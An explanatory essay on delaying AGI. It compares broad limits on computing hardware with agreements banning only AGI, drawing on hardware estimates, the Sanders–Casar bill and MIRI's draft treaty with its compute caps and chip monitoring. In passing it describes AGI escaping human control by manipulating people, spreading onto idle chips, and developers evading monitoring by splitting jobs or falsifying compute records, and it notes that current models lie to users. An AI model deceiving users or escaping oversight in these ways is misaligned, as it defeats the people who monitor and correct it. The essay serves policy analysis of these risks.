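# Restricting computing in general or agreeing only not to build AGI: costs, benefits and the difficulty of agreement

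## From banning computers to banning AGI: what is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at human level or better across nearly all cognitive work, such as writing software and planning experiments. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI, are trying to build such systems. Many researchers fear that humans would lose control of them and, in the worst case, go extinct. Some conclude that the world should delay AGI until somebody knows how to build it safely.

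Governments could try to delay AGI in two ways. A broad computing restriction would limit the production, power or ownership of computers in general, whatever people use them for. An AGI-only agreement would forbid building general or superhuman AI and restrict hardware only as far as that ban requires. Both involve hardware because of how developers build modern AI.

### Why AI needs so many chips

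An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. To train a model, the developer starts with random parameters, feeds the model trillions of fragments of text, and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next fragment a little better. Later rounds of training reward the model for finishing tasks. Running a model means using the trained parameters to answer questions or do work.

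Training and running an AI system both use compute, or processing power. Engineers measure it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, and running takes about two. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion fragments therefore takes roughly 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip that is the usual unit for counting AI hardware, performs about 10^15 operations per second. One H100 at full speed would take about 3,200 years to train this model. Twenty thousand of them, at a more realistic 40% of full speed, would take about five months.

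The chips are specialised because almost all of this arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into small pieces that a chip works on at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has relatively few, powerful cores for varied jobs, while a graphics processor (GPU), such as the H100, has thousands of simpler ones. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into large data centres with very fast connections. Only a few factories, or fabs, can make the most advanced chips. Regulators therefore have physical things to count and inspect, which is rarely the case with software.

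Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. In theory, the same 20,000 chips could run 400,000 copies of the finished model at once, each producing ten fragments of text per second, or about four million in total. Memory limits make the real figure lower. A law against training would therefore leave a great deal of AI in use, and it would also leave the chips in place unless it covered them too.

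### Where the word "Butlerian" comes from

People who discuss such bans often call them "Butlerian", a word that goes back to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. His *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper dated 13 June 1863, described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. Butler thought machines would eventually be to humans what humans are to horses and dogs. He expected them to treat humans well, but he still called for people to destroy every machine of every sort and return to the primeval condition of the race. If this proved impossible, he argued, that would only show that human servitude to machines had already begun.

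The letter was the first part Butler wrote of *Erewhon*, his 1872 satire. In the book's imaginary country, a learned tract against machines set off a revolution about five centuries before the narrator arrives. Its author fears how fast machines are changing, not any machine that already exists. He wants the more advanced ones destroyed, although he admits that they are harmless in themselves. On the question of where to stop, he asks who can draw any line. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" reportedly kills half the population. The winners, who invented several new weapons during the war, wreck the more complicated machines and burn the engineering treatises and the workshops. Three hundred years later, antiquarians dig up the fragments and work out what each machine did, with no intention of using them.

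It is debatable how seriously Butler meant any of this. The popular form of the idea comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), set thousands of years after the Butlerian Jihad, a war against "thinking machines". Plough's *Maniacal Visions* traces the name to *Erewhon* and quotes the commandment that came out of the war: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

Taken literally, the commandment is about minds, but the society that keeps it appears to do without computers of any kind, perhaps even pocket calculators. Fear of extinction is only part of the reason. One of Herbert's characters recalls that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, and the machines' owners enslaved them. Another objects that machines increase the number of things people do without thinking. Those complaints apply even to quite simple devices, so a reader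 can take from the same novel either a ban on computers or a taboo on artificial minds.

Writers on AI use "Butlerian jihad" in two senses. In arguments about AI risk, a "full Butlerian jihad" can mean destroying all computers, and someone who proposes banning chip factories altogether may use the same phrase. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in an essay published by November 2021, called for a Butlerian jihad against AI but meant only a taboo on machines with minds like ours. He argues on moral grounds that people should regard such machines as abominations, rather than decide whether to build them by calculating expected benefits and risks. The taboo would not apply to laptops or payroll systems.

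The word "jihad" also makes it easy to confuse how much a restriction forbids with how violently it is enforced. James Poulos, in Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, applies the label to violent measures such as airstrikes on data centres. He rejects them on religious grounds and would have people switch the machines off voluntarily. The novelist Benjamín Labatut opens Harper's Magazine's *The Gods of Logic* (2024) by wondering whether the dead of Herbert's war numbered in the millions, billions or trillions. But a government can limit chips through licences and inspections, as it limits explosives, and it can enforce a narrow ban on AGI with bombs.

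### Seven places to draw the line

Several restrictions fall between destroying every computer and forbidding one kind of AI. The table runs from the broadest restriction to the narrowest, and its last column gives the most obvious way somebody could still work towards AGI under each.

| The law forbids | Still legal | Route to AGI that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| All computers | Machines and electrical devices without a processor | Rebuilding computers in secret |
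| Advanced fabs | Every computer that already exists, and new chips of older designs | Better methods on the existing stock of chips |
| Powerful chips | Phones, laptops and weaker chips in any number | Linking very many weak chips |
| Large concentrations of chips | Powerful chips in small groups | Spreading one job over many sites |
| Large training runs | Data centres of any size, existing models, and training below the cap | Smaller runs with better methods |
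| AI research | Ordinary computing and the use of existing AI | Secret research, or scaling up methods already known |
| Superintelligence alone | All other AI, including systems just short of the line | Building up to the line and then crossing it |

The first three rows are broad computing restrictions. Each would apply the same rule to a weather service that wants a new supercomputer and a company that wants to train AGI. A limit on concentrations of chips is also broad if it covers every large data centre regardless of purpose, but it belongs to an AGI-only agreement if it allows large data centres and has inspectors check that nobody is training AGI inside. Draft AGI-only agreements also include rules from higher up the table, because a promise not to build something means little if nobody can check it.

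A ban on research is hard to place in this order. It takes away no hardware, so most people would never notice it, but it intrudes more than a chip limit on the people it does affect, because it forbids them to investigate certain questions, perhaps even on an ordinary computer at home. It aims to slow algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Such progress also weakens a chip limit set today, because better methods make any given number of chips more dangerous.

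The agreements in the last row also differ from one another. Read strictly, a treaty against superintelligence alone would permit an AI that matches human professionals at everything but exceeds them at nothing. An AGI-only agreement, as defined above, forbids that system too. The difference may be small in practice, because a developer with such a system could run hundreds of thousands of copies and set them to work on building superintelligence.

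### The trade-off curve

In late 2021, in an online argument about how to stop dangerous AI, one participant described the options as points on a single curve. Destroying all computers would stop AGI development indefinitely, while destroying none would not slow it at all. In between, each additional computer destroyed would delay AGI but also disrupt the economy, because people were using that computer to run a supply chain, do useful work or play video games.

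Computers differ enormously in how much they contribute to AGI and how much everyday life depends on them. Twenty thousand AI chips in a training cluster contribute a great deal to AGI and, for now, matter less to everyday life, while the opposite is true of the processors in hospitals and banks. A ban that starts with AI chips should therefore delay AGI considerably with moderate disruption, but each additional year of delay would cause more disruption as the ban spreads to ordinary computers. If that is right, it makes sense to stop expanding the ban early.

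Participants in the same argument gave reasons to think that only a narrow range of restrictions would be inexpensive. CPUs can do much of what GPUs do, and one participant half-remembered a paper in which a farm of CPUs had kept up with the GPUs of the time (its authors worked for Intel, which sells CPUs). Chip designers would study how the law distinguished forbidden chips from permitted ones, then design an AI chip that qualified as permitted. Someone also suggested limiting any one computer to 10^15 operations per second, which is about one H100. That limit would not stop people from dividing a job among thousands of home computers, as volunteers once did to search for alien radio signals. A restriction that prevented all these workarounds might have to remove many more chips than it first seemed to need, which would make it more expensive.

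They also disagreed about how much a delay would help, for example if somebody destroyed every fab on Earth. One side argued that a generation later, the world would have rebuilt the fabs, or methods would have improved enough to build AGI on the old server farms, and everyone would be back where they started. The other side answered that the benefit depends on how close AGI was. If it had been six months to two years away, ten extra years would multiply the time for safety research by five to twenty.

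All of this was a thought experiment, some of it involving imaginary nanomachines that melt GPUs, and nobody in the discussion had measured the curve. The curve still helps show what the choice involves, but it covers only delay and economic disruption. The case for the narrower kind of ban rests largely on two claims about other factors.

One argument, which is about politics, holds that a broad ban on computing would gain little over an agreement not to build AGI. Either would delay AGI for long only if the countries able to build it went along, above all the United States and China, and persuading them may be far harder than anything else. Economists would call agreement the binding constraint, meaning that easing any other constraint changes little. If *p* is the chance that the major powers agree and *d* is the delay that follows if they do, the expected delay is *p* × *d*. With invented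 numbers, an AGI-only agreement that has a 10% chance and would last ten years is worth one expected year. A broad restriction that would last thirty years needs at least a 3.3% chance to match it, even before counting the harm it would do. If governments are less willing to give up computers than to give up AGI, a smaller *p* could easily cancel the extra twenty years. And if they ever became frightened enough to accept the broad ban, they would presumably have accepted the narrow one too. The argument assumes that the narrow agreement, once signed, would keep AGI from being built for a useful length of time.

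The other claim is about the long-run future. People who want to delay AGI usually want to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-run potential. A restriction harsh enough to wreck the economy, or one that no later generation could lift, might itself cause such a catastrophe, because people would survive but never achieve most of what they could have. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay took the opposite view of waiting, arguing that a pause of a few centuries gives up none of AI's benefits because they will still be available in a hundred or a thousand years. That holds only if the civilisation at the end of the pause is still able and free to reverse the decision.

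## How limits on all powerful computing would work

Governments could limit computing in general by stopping research into faster chips, stopping fabs from making fast chips, or limiting the machines that people already own. A research ban would take years to have much effect, and few people outside the industry would notice it. Almost everybody would notice if existing machines were withdrawn, though this would work much sooner.

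### Stopping research and production

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly around 2012, argues that this trend would quickly end if all research stopped. Manufacturers would find a few more savings in their existing processes, and then chips would stop improving.

Developers could still get more compute under a research ban. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the compute in a training run is the product of four numbers: the length of the run, the number of processors, the peak speed of each processor, and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The ban fixes only the peak speed, so a developer who wants ten times as much compute can buy ten times as many chips, as long as the fabs keep making them.

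Most of Branwen's essay is therefore about fabs. Fewer than 14 companies do most of the world's chip manufacturing, while many well-known firms, such as AMD, only design chips and pay other companies to make them. New fabs have also become much more expensive. By Branwen's figures, one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is likely to need more than $32 billion for its 2028 generation of chips. Companies dropped out as the price rose. A 2012 presentation that Branwen cites listed 20 manufacturers for the old 130-nanometre process but only five for the 22- and 20-nanometre processes, which were then among the newest (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in large numbers, and all three depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print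 the finest patterns.

Branwen thinks economics would prevent manufacturers from scattering into small, hidden plants to escape regulation. Fabs make chips more cheaply as they gain size and experience, so a small plant's chips would be expensive and progress would slow, as the regulator intended. A large plant would be very difficult to hide, unlike a methamphetamine lab, which can fit in a bathroom. A fab can use 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity and 40 miles of pipe for purified water, and Intel expected to put 24,000 tons of reinforcing steel into a single site.

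A temporary limit on production could set a concentrated industry back for longer than the limit lasts, as the 2011 floods in Thailand suggest. The floods struck the hub of a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives, and shipments took until September 2012 to recover. Branwen bought a drive for $51 in March 2011. A year later an equivalent drive was priced at $100, when the earlier trend pointed to about $25. Branwen's forecasts assumed that manufacturers would not catch up with a burst of delayed improvements, and prices then fell even more slowly than he had forecast. In 2017 the cloud-storage company Backblaze found that costs were still falling more slowly than before the floods. The floods may explain only part of this slowdown, because the industry also merged down to three manufacturers over the same period.

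Branwen asked whether regulators could delay whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, rather than AGI. He did not argue that anybody should do it. He expected emulation to depend on fast hardware and AGI to depend more on clever methods, so slowing the hardware would have made AGI more likely to come first. AI has since come to need so many chips that his analysis applies to AGI better than he had reason to expect. His doubts also apply. He thought China was very unlikely to join, partly because its government puts economic growth first and tends to see international agreements as tools of a hostile system.

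### The chips that already exist

If every fab stopped tomorrow, the chips already in data centres, offices and homes would go on working, because a processor has no moving parts and uses up no materials. Nobody could replace the ones that failed, but the decline would be slow. If one chip in ten failed each year (an invented rate), about a third would still work after ten years. Owners could also move chips from less valuable work to AI, or accept longer training runs. A run that takes 20,000 H100s five months would take 10,000 of them ten months.

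Stopping production of AI chips would keep the world's stock from growing. If the stock would otherwise have doubled every year, then after five years it would be 1/32 of what it would have been. This would help a great deal if AGI needs far more hardware than exists today. If existing hardware is enough, preventing AGI would also require taking machines away.

Josh Cogliati, who has written several proposals for limiting hardware, says in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* (2023) that the world would have to stop making powerful chips and also remove the ones it has. He expects production to be easier to stop because the equipment is so specialised, while removing computers might just create a black market. He thinks an immediate ban would cause chaos, so governments would have to phase in the limits to give people time to adapt.

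### How powerful a computer is safe?

Cogliati became interested in the question through nuclear engineering. Engineers can handle uranium safely because they know how much of it, in what arrangement, will start a chain reaction. Nobody has a comparable theory for computers, so nobody can tell from a machine's speed and memory whether it could run a dangerous AGI. Cogliati therefore tried to find one computer that is surely safe and another that is surely dangerous, and then to narrow the gap between them.

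Cogliati's safe computer is a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 kibibytes of memory, enough for about 65,000 characters of text. To escape human control, an AGI would have to manipulate people, the physical environment or other computers. Manipulating people probably takes fluent language, but an adult's vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in the memory uncompressed, even with the meanings left out. Manipulating the environment takes some ability to simulate it. Simulating a cube of just 10 × 10 × 10 points, with nine four-byte numbers for each point, would take 36,000 bytes for the starting state and another 36,000 for the final state, which is more than the computer's whole memory. Cogliati concludes that a single Commodore 64 could do neither, but he is less sure about a network of them.

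He puts the world's ten fastest supercomputers at the other end of the range. By one common estimate, simulating a human brain takes about 20 million billion operations per second, and these machines perform at least three times that many. They are 2.4 trillion times faster than a Commodore 64, and the safe limit could be almost anywhere between the two.

Cogliati uses past experience to narrow the range. He considers the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 mebibytes of memory that performed 160 million operations per second, probably safe. Home computers caught up with it in the late 1990s, so practically any programmer since then has had access to that much computing power, and nobody has built AGI with it. This argument is weaker than his argument about the Commodore 64, since it shows only that people have not succeeded so far with the methods they knew. He is undecided about the Raspberry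 Pi 4B, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. He considers IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, probably dangerous because it could have trained a 2022 chatbot model in under a year.

Cogliati (2025) would personally accept a limit close to the bottom of this range. He wrote that he would gladly swap his computer, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, for one with 512 kilobytes, a floppy drive and a modem if doing so removed the danger from uncontrolled AGI and nuclear bombs. The replacement would be roughly a home computer of 1985, with about a fifty-thousandth of the memory, and would still handle email, word processing and simple spreadsheets. In a comment under the name jrincayc, he said he was willing to restrict everyone to 512 KiB of memory and 2 mebibytes of disk space as part of a wider programme against existential risk.

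### How little hardware AGI might need

Whether such drastic limits would be necessary depends on how powerful a computer must be to run AGI. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), made the most detailed case that an ordinary computer would be enough. He gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming graphics card at the time, could run AGI at human speed, assuming that people already knew how to build AGI and had spent about three years making it more efficient. By AGI he meant a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

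Byrnes uses the human brain to estimate how much computation is enough for human-level intelligence. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. If a computer needs about one operation to do the work of one signal, it would need at most 10^14 operations per second, and the games card can do 8.3 × 10^13.

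He considers even this generous, because an AGI would not have to simulate nerve cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He would therefore cut the brain figure by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits he has no justification for that number.

Byrnes also compared the brain with language models to estimate how much memory would be needed. He first estimated that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit on the games card and could be read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That would exceed the card's 24 gigabytes of memory and take ten times as long to read through. Byrnes kept his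 original probabilities, which seems a little optimistic about the card, although most people can do science without a memory like Peek's.

One comment on Byrnes's essay objects to the speed comparison because the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment, so a program that imitated the brain might run far below that speed. Byrnes worried most that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with enormous amounts of hardware.

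Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has guessed much lower. Byrnes quotes him as saying that he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close. He added that a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the last part, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory and he suspects the world is too complicated for that. Yudkowsky did not derive these figures from the brain, and distrusts attempts to do so. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he compared such attempts to estimating how much electricity an AI uses from how much energy a human uses. He argued that so many steps lie behind each quantity that you can learn almost nothing about one from the other. This is a fair criticism of Byrnes,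 but Yudkowsky's own figure has little visible support.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected AGI to need far more. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts was that AGI would need 3 × 10^17 operations per second five years after it was first demonstrated. The table compares all these figures with the speed of an H100 chip (about 10^15 operations per second). The speeds are rough because manufacturers measure them in different ways.

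| Machine or estimate | Operations per second | Compared with one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 (Cogliati: almost certainly safe alone) | 2.5 × 10^4 | 40 billion times slower |
| Home computer of 1995 (Yudkowsky: possibly enough in the end) | at most about 10^8 | 10 million times slower |
| Cray-1 (Cogliati: probably safe) | 1.6 × 10^8 | 6 million times slower |
| Raspberry Pi 4B (Cogliati: unknown) | 1.35 × 10^10 | 74,000 times slower |
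| RTX 4090 games card (Byrnes: 75% likely to be enough) | 8.3 × 10^13 | 12 times slower |
| Top-ten supercomputer, 2023 (Cogliati: almost certainly dangerous) | at least 6 × 10^16 | 60 times faster |
| Metaculus median for AGI | 3 × 10^17 | 300 times faster |

Yudkowsky's figure and the Metaculus median differ by a factor of about three billion. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AGI, since Byrnes thinks the Metaculus definition is much easier to meet than his own. It is also partly about time, since Yudkowsky was describing what people might achieve after centuries of work, while Metaculus forecasters were predicting what they would achieve within five years. Both could be right, in which case a limit that has to last ten years could be much higher than one that has to last for ever.

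All three estimates are for running a finished AGI. A ceiling might be easier to set if training always took far more hardware than running, as it does for today's models, but Byrnes doubts that it always will. Growing up to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. If AGI learned as efficiently, someone with a few dozen gaming graphics cards might be able to train it. Even if it learned less efficiently, a stolen copy of a finished model would still run on a single card.

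### How a low ceiling reaches ordinary machines

A cautious government would set its limit below the lowest estimate it took seriously, then lower it further because people can connect computers. Cogliati suspects that the legal limit should be at least a thousand times lower than the level believed to be safe. A limit a thousand times below Byrnes's gaming card would be about 8 × 10^10 operations per second, which is equivalent to six Raspberry Pis and roughly a tenth of the speed of a recent smartphone. A limit a thousand times below Yudkowsky's 1995 computer would be 10^5 operations per second, or four Commodore 64s.

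So even a limit based on Byrnes's estimate, which is far from the most pessimistic, would mean withdrawing most of the world's phones and laptops. A government could avoid this by accepting more risk, or by relying on the forecasters and limiting only data centres. But it would then permit hardware that some researchers think is more than enough for AGI.

A low ceiling would also lose much of the advantage that Branwen found in the industry's concentration. Three companies make the most advanced processors, but the limit would be far below these. Cogliati estimated that a desktop computer as fast as a Cray-1 needs only 0.35-micrometre chips, made with a 1990s process much coarser than the 130-nanometre one that had 20 manufacturers. Regulators would have to watch everyone able to make chips with 1990s technology. The related lesson Branwen drew from nuclear weapons is that governments can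 control the most advanced designs much more easily than crude ones from decades ago. A low ceiling would probably prevent AGI if it could be enforced, while a high one would be easier to enforce but might not prevent AGI.

### Why slower hardware might make AGI safer

The limits described so far are meant to make AGI impossible, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has a reason for wanting slower hardware even if AGI arrives in the end. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises his argument that hardware and understanding can substitute for each other. Developers with a great deal of hardware can try enormous numbers of possibilities until something works, without understanding why, while developers with less have to know more about what they are building. Bostrom thinks that a system people understand is probably less dangerous.

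Bostrom has other reasons for preferring slower hardware progress. It would give people longer to prepare and leave fewer idle chips for a new AGI to spread onto (writers on AI call such a stock a hardware overhang). Cheap hardware also allows small projects to compete, and they may care less about safety. Faster hardware might have one advantage, because a sudden leap could leave a single group in charge and spare the world a struggle between several, but on balance he opposes it.

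The argument from understanding fits the way companies now build AI quite well, since they train a model first and then have to study it to find out how it works. But people can learn to build something efficiently without learning to control it. A ceiling would push researchers short of chips to work hard on better methods. Those methods might undermine the ceiling by making AGI possible on smaller and smaller machines, without making it any safer.

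Bostrom also suggests that computers may already be good enough for most of the ways they help people communicate and deliberate, so slower progress would do little harm there. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same guide, counters that people in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s enough computing power, but neither could have known what they would be giving up.

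### Using ordinary processors instead

If a government banned only AI chips, developers could turn to ordinary processors, which is why Cogliati thinks a ban on graphics processors alone would fail. How practical the switch would be depends on how many ordinary processors they would need. The computer architect John Hennessy (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* why specialised chips became preferred to ordinary processors for AI. They work on many numbers at once, do more arithmetic each time they access memory, and use less of their resources to control which operation comes next.

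It would take about 74,000 Raspberry Pis to match one H100, so replacing a cluster of 20,000 H100s would take around 1.5 billion. At six watts each, they would draw about nine gigawatts, compared with roughly 14 megawatts for the H100s, and they still could not exchange results fast enough. Server processors would do better because they are much faster than a Raspberry Pi, but the developer would still pay more for each operation than with H100s. A ban on AI chips would therefore be a serious obstacle to training at today's scale.

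Using many weak computers in place of powerful chips hardly threatens a ban on today's training methods, but it could defeat a ban meant to prevent an efficient AGI. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming graphics card could be enough for AGI, the substitute would need far fewer computers than today's training methods would. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis would match the card's speed on paper, and a university could buy that many.

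### Whether a limit would come in time

Chip policy can take years to have an effect. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip factory in May 2020, and production began about five years later. In a 2025 debate about whether the United States should try to keep chip-making out of China, one sceptic argued that if AI took off before about 2028, policies on building chip factories would come too late to affect it. Another participant answered that AGI might arrive neither very soon nor in the distant future, and that policy could still matter a great deal if it came between 2025 and 2035.

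Closing a chip factory is much quicker than building one, so a worldwide stop could cut off the supply of new chips within months. If AGI were two years away, however, developers might already have most of the chips they needed. A research ban would then achieve almost nothing and a production stop only a little, which leaves the most disruptive option, limiting the machines already in use. If AGI were fifteen years away, the milder measures would have time to work. Broad restrictions are therefore least disruptive when the danger seems remote, which is also when governments have the least reason to adopt them.

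The sceptic also argued that banning trade in something valuable usually works like a large tax, raising the price while smugglers keep supplying it. Others replied that chips are unusually easy to control because so few companies can make them, and that a ban can be useful without catching every chip. Both points seem right for advanced chips. Smuggling would be a much bigger problem with a 1985-level ceiling, since every old laptop would be contraband.

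### Could a ceiling allow only the dangerous kind of AGI?

In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, Cogliati later raised an odder problem with his own idea, asking what happens if a limit stops large AGIs but not small ones. He discusses MIRI's proposed limits, which cover chips made with processes of 28 nanometres or smaller and computers that perform more than 15,840 trillion operations per second (about 16 H100s).

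Cogliati argues that the least hardware that can run any AGI (*m*) is probably less than the least that can run an ethical AGI (*e*), meaning one that reliably avoids harming others. Deleting the part of the smallest possible ethical AGI that works out which atoms other beings are using would leave a smaller AGI that takes whatever atoms it wants. If the legal limit falls between *m* and *e*, people can still build AGI, but only unethical AGI. He allows that the gap might not exist, for example if every AGI works out ethics for itself or if ethics takes hardly any extra hardware.

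Some readers disputed the conclusion of *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*. One said that if the limit is high enough to allow superintelligence, everyone dies anyway, because the chance of getting an ethical one at random is infinitesimal. Cogliati answered that if the chance were, say, 10%, lowering the limit into the gap would eliminate it. Another reader argued that *e* is not fixed, since nobody can build an ethical AGI on any hardware today but better research might change that. Cogliati replied that he meant the physical minimum under any technology, and conceded that this is very hard to determine.

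The objection is correct but incomplete, because a lower limit also makes it less likely that anyone builds AGI at all. To use invented numbers, suppose that with a high limit the chance of AGI is 80%, and one AGI in ten is ethical. The chance of disaster is then 72%. If lowering the limit into the gap cuts the chance of AGI to 50%, any AGI built will be unethical, but the chance of disaster still falls to 50%. In this example, the lower limit increases the chance of disaster only if the chance of AGI stays above 72%.

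A limit on computing power could make AGI more dangerous if it stayed in place for a very long time. Over ten years, a low limit might prevent AGI altogether. Over several centuries, somebody might well build a small AGI, while the limit would have ruled out the larger, safer kind. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit once researchers knew how to build an ethical AGI, provided the computers still allowed were powerful enough for that research.

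## How an agreement only against building AGI would work

Under an agreement that forbids only AGI, an inspector or a court must be able to tell whether somebody is building it, but nobody has to settle how fast a computer can safely be. Legislators could forbid building systems with certain capabilities. They could also forbid certain kinds of research or any attempt to build AGI, or forbid training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose. Each rule leaves obvious gaps, so most drafts combine several.

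### Forbidding a capability

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress on 23 September 2026 relies mostly on capabilities. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the AI had to exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also include any AI capable of disempowering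 humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The earlier definition would have banned an AI that only equalled human professionals, but the new one would allow it unless officials thought it could disempower humanity. The bill therefore moved from something close to a ban on AGI towards a ban on superintelligence alone. The earlier wording might also have covered existing chatbots, which can arguably already match most people at a fairly broad range of tasks.

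The bill also covers some weaker systems. It would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read strictly, this could apply to products already on sale, because current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, so its reach would depend heavily on how officials interpreted the listed characteristics.

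A ban on capabilities also tends to take effect late, because developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training. The sponsors would therefore pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building and get approval before releasing anything. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, says the department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors think, it may be too late to destroy one once it has been built, so reviewing plans is the more important safeguard. Officials cannot test a model from its plan, but they can check how much compute the company intends to use.

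The bill is still in committee and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A Labour MP has introduced a similar British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a type of bill that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

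### Forbidding an intention or a line of research

The Sanders–Casar bill also takes account of offenders' state of mind. It would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers, and for individuals outside companies, who violate it recklessly. In law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

A government could go further and make it a crime to try to build AGI. A person who asked online what such a law might look like noted that courts already judge states of mind. A killing is murder only if the killer meant it and did not reasonably believe that their own life was in danger. A law could similarly forbid attempts to write programs that learn, perform tasks or answer questions "in full generality". The same person expected developers to claim, to get around the law, that they were building a scientific tool that is good at thinking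 and bad at acting. The law would have to cover such tools too.

The questioner thought that even a law people could easily evade would slow research. Researchers generally want to publish their work, and want society to see it as good or at least harmless. The FBI could also discourage them by investigating attempts at AGI, even if it had to charge people with some loosely related crime.

Another participant distinguished between a policy that makes AGI research illegal in the United States and one that stops everybody in the world, including intelligence agencies. This distinction seems right. American export rules once made it illegal to send strong encryption abroad, but people exported it anyway. A law against intentions might work quite well on universities and large companies, which have a lot to lose and employ many people who could testify. It would do little about a secret project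 run by a foreign government, which is what the parties to a treaty would worry about most.

Thorough enforcement of a ban on AGI could restrict ordinary computing more than some of the hardware limits in the previous section. One participant in the discussion suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that programmers should need a licence and government permission for anything they write. Inspectors would check that programs were not secretly calling a neural network, and phones and home computers would become terminals for licensed data centres.

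### Forbidding large training runs

The size of a training run can be measured, so it is easier to judge than an intention. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an international agreement based on this measure. Their draft is in practice an AGI-only agreement, although its title refers to superintelligence, because they want to stop progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

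The agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the authorities would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would need no approval.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the most powerful model of its time. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so that 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model then than it does today.

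A developer who breaks the law can falsify its records of how many operations a run used, so inspectors need something they can count from outside. In practice that means chips, so even an agreement aimed only at AGI has to control some hardware.

Under MIRI's draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would first find existing AI chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers' tips. It would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is easier because so few companies make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the capacity of 16 H100 chips) together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

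Inspectors in a monitored facility would first determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Running existing models would remain legal, so people could keep using the chatbots they have. At first the inspectors would need constant physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later handle some of the monitoring, which would reduce inspections and let owners do more with their chips.

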